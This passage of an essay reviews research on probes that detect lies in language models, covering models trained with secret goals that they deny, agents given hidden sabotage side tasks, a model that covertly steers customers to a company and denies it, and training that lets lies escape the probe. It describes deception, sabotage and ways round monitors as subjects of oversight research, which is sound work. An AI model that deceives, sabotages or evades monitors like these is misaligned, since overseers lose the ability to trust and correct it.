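Success is also hard to interpret because researchers can use only models whose lies somebody can detect somehow. To confirm that a model has a secret, they need a situation in which it reveals that secret. A model that never revealed its aims, even in its reasoning, couldn't be included in the test set.

Cooney and colleagues described each secret in a prompt, had the model act on it, and then trained the model on edited records of this behaviour without the prompt. They acknowledge that the result probably still resembles instructed behaviour. A model might instead learn to deceive because ordinary training happened to reward it, and these experiments don't show that its activations would look similar. Success on a trained model therefore shows that a detector can find one kind of concealed belief, but not how often it would miss deception in models that came to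 deceive unprompted.

### The strongest evidence for probes

*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, reports much better results, including on some of the same models. It argues that earlier probes were too simple and their training data too narrow. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts what the model has reason to believe, and in most cases the conversation itself shows that the statement is false.

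The researchers also removed several incidental features. About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and "No" is the reverse, so the label can't be inferred from either word alone. They also controlled for conversation length. Where they used answers that models had written, they mixed in answers from elsewhere so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a cue.

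The first main test was detecting sabotage. Models worked as agents on ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". In 14 scenarios from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's visible actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the best probe had 0.980 and the best monitor 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. For the largest Qwen agent, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using the model Kimi K3, and it cost far less to run. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full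 set.

The second test covered lies that nobody could recognise from the transcript. The researchers took seven of the model types that Cooney and colleagues had trained, built an eighth, and asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't. The probes' AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, about 0.82 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for the one that fails at maths. An honest denial and a lie can have the same words here, so the probes must use something other than the wording. But a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny that it lied, did equally well, with a median AUC of 0.91.

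The third test used answers to 90 politically sensitive questions by models from Chinese developers. The AUC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. This is the most natural test in the study because the falsehoods came from the developers' own training rather than from the experimenters. It is also fairly easy, because the researchers kept only the answers that their judge, another language model, rated clearly true or clearly false. Official phrasing may also have helped the probes.

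### Are these test cases proxies too?

The sabotage cases are proxies because the agents were instructed to carry out the side task. As with Kumar's failed lies, the probe may recognise the instruction. The study partly rules this out by counting an agent's steps before the sabotage as honest, even though the agent already has its secret instructions. A probe that only recognised instructions would flag those steps. In one published example, the score crosses the threshold exactly when the sabotage starts. But many of the other honest steps come from runs without secret instructions, so recognising the instructions could still raise the AUC. A separate AUC for the runs with a side task would show by how much.

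An explicit instruction also makes it obvious to the agent that it is doing something the user didn't ask for. An agent that had convinced itself that the sabotage served the user might sincerely answer "No", and a detector of known falsehoods would then miss it. The monitors in the comparison didn't have access to the agent's instructions, but the probe's input came from a model that did. If a harmful aim comes from training, there is no such instruction, and the probe might lose some of its advantage.

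Two choices probably make the results look better than a developer could expect. On BashArena, general questions raised too many false alarms in long runs, so the researchers asked, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That question describes their own experiment, whereas a developer wouldn't know in advance what form the misbehaviour would take. They also set each detector's threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate on that data is 1 per cent by construction.

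The model that fails at maths shows how hard it can be to explain a miss. *Telling FIBS* argues that the model may not believe it has this goal when it is only asked about it. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits the explanation, but the example also made the lie visible in the conversation, and the probes had been trained mainly on such lies. Researchers need independent evidence of the belief, because if they can attribute every miss to a missing belief, no result would count against the probe.

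The study is still the best evidence that lie detection can carry over to new situations. Its probes were trained mostly on short, artificial conversations that the monitored models hadn't written, yet they worked on long agent runs, political answers and most of the trained secrets. A probe that relied on a single feature of its training data would be unlikely to pass such different tests. These results make it more likely that the probes would detect some kinds of spontaneous deception, but a developer can't tell from them which kinds or how often.

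### Does the model recognise the test?

All of these experiments would be less informative if models treated them as tests. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see various prompts in real use. Most models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real software developers. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher" for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones.

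The questions may have led the models to think about tests, so the answers show only that a model can recognise a test when asked. A probe could in principle determine whether it also does so unasked, since a probe needs no question. Researchers would train it on activations from benchmark prompts and real prompts, and a high AUC would seem to show that the model distinguishes the two.

But such a probe has the same weakness as a lie detector trained on proxies, because benchmark prompts and real prompts also differ in format. A MASK prompt sets up a dramatic scene and ends with a pointed question, whereas a software developer's prompt may be a list of rules for handling documents. The probe could learn the layout, which any language model represents whether or not it suspects a test. To check, researchers could rewrite real requests in the benchmark's layout and benchmark questions in the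 layout of real requests, with a placebo rewrite of each, as in the test for AI-text detectors. If the score follows the layout, the probe is detecting format. Without such a comparison, a high AUC is no evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

### What a safety report can claim

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for instance that there is at least a 95 per cent chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it only detects something that tends to go with lying. They find this plausible, and the results of *Telling FIBS* support it.

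One of the study's own experiments shows why those results don't establish the strong hope. The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but it behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, when the prompt identified the user as a business customer. It flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials when the prompt identified a free user. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is in its role for free users.

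Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has such a goal, asks it once, and the detector raises no alarm. The probability falls to 1.5 per cent with the error rates for business customers, but stays at 20 per cent with those for free users. The developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing when the model pursues the goal, which the audit was meant to determine.

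An alarm is more informative. With the error rates for business customers, it would raise the probability from 20 to 92 per cent. But a false alarm becomes more likely over a long task. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step, an honest agent has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in 100 steps. A single alarm in a long run is therefore a reason to read the transcript, but it does not establish deceit.

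The strongest claim a report can make from a detector trained on proxies is something like: "At a threshold we fixed in advance, the detector caught 90 per cent of the lies in these named collections and flagged 1 per cent of honest answers. It flagged no more of the new model's answers in our tests than we would expect from an honest model." The report may add that this makes deceit of the kinds tested less likely in the situations tested. It shouldn't give a miss rate for spontaneous strategic deception or conclude that the model is honest.

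Readers can judge such a claim only if the report also discloses how the developer arrived at it:

- **The source of the lies.** The report should state who wrote them, whether anyone had instructed the model to lie, and what evidence there is that the model believed otherwise.
- **Results for each kind of lie.** An average over the eight models in *Telling FIBS* would hide the AUC of 0.63.
- **Choices made after seeing test results.** These include the threshold, the layer that the probe examines and the wording of any follow-up question.
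- **Tests for incidental features.** The most useful are true answers given under an instruction to lie, and true and false answers placed after the same prompt.
- **The roles and users covered.** An audit that questioned the Bird Labs model only as a free user would have found almost nothing.
- **Any use of the detector in training.** Error rates measured before such training may no longer apply.

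A widely cited 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe and reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the published code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent.

*Scaling Trends* trained models to please a simulated reviewer who usually preferred a lie to the truth unless a probe flagged the lie. The probe caught 99 per cent of the lies in the original data, but after training, 14 per cent of the answers from the largest Llama model and 34 per cent from the smallest were deceptive and unflagged.

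A developer could make a stronger claim by testing the detector on confirmed cases of spontaneous deception, perhaps from this year's incident records. If it caught all of 30 independent cases, the earlier calculation for forgeries would put its miss rate on that kind of deception below about 10 per cent.
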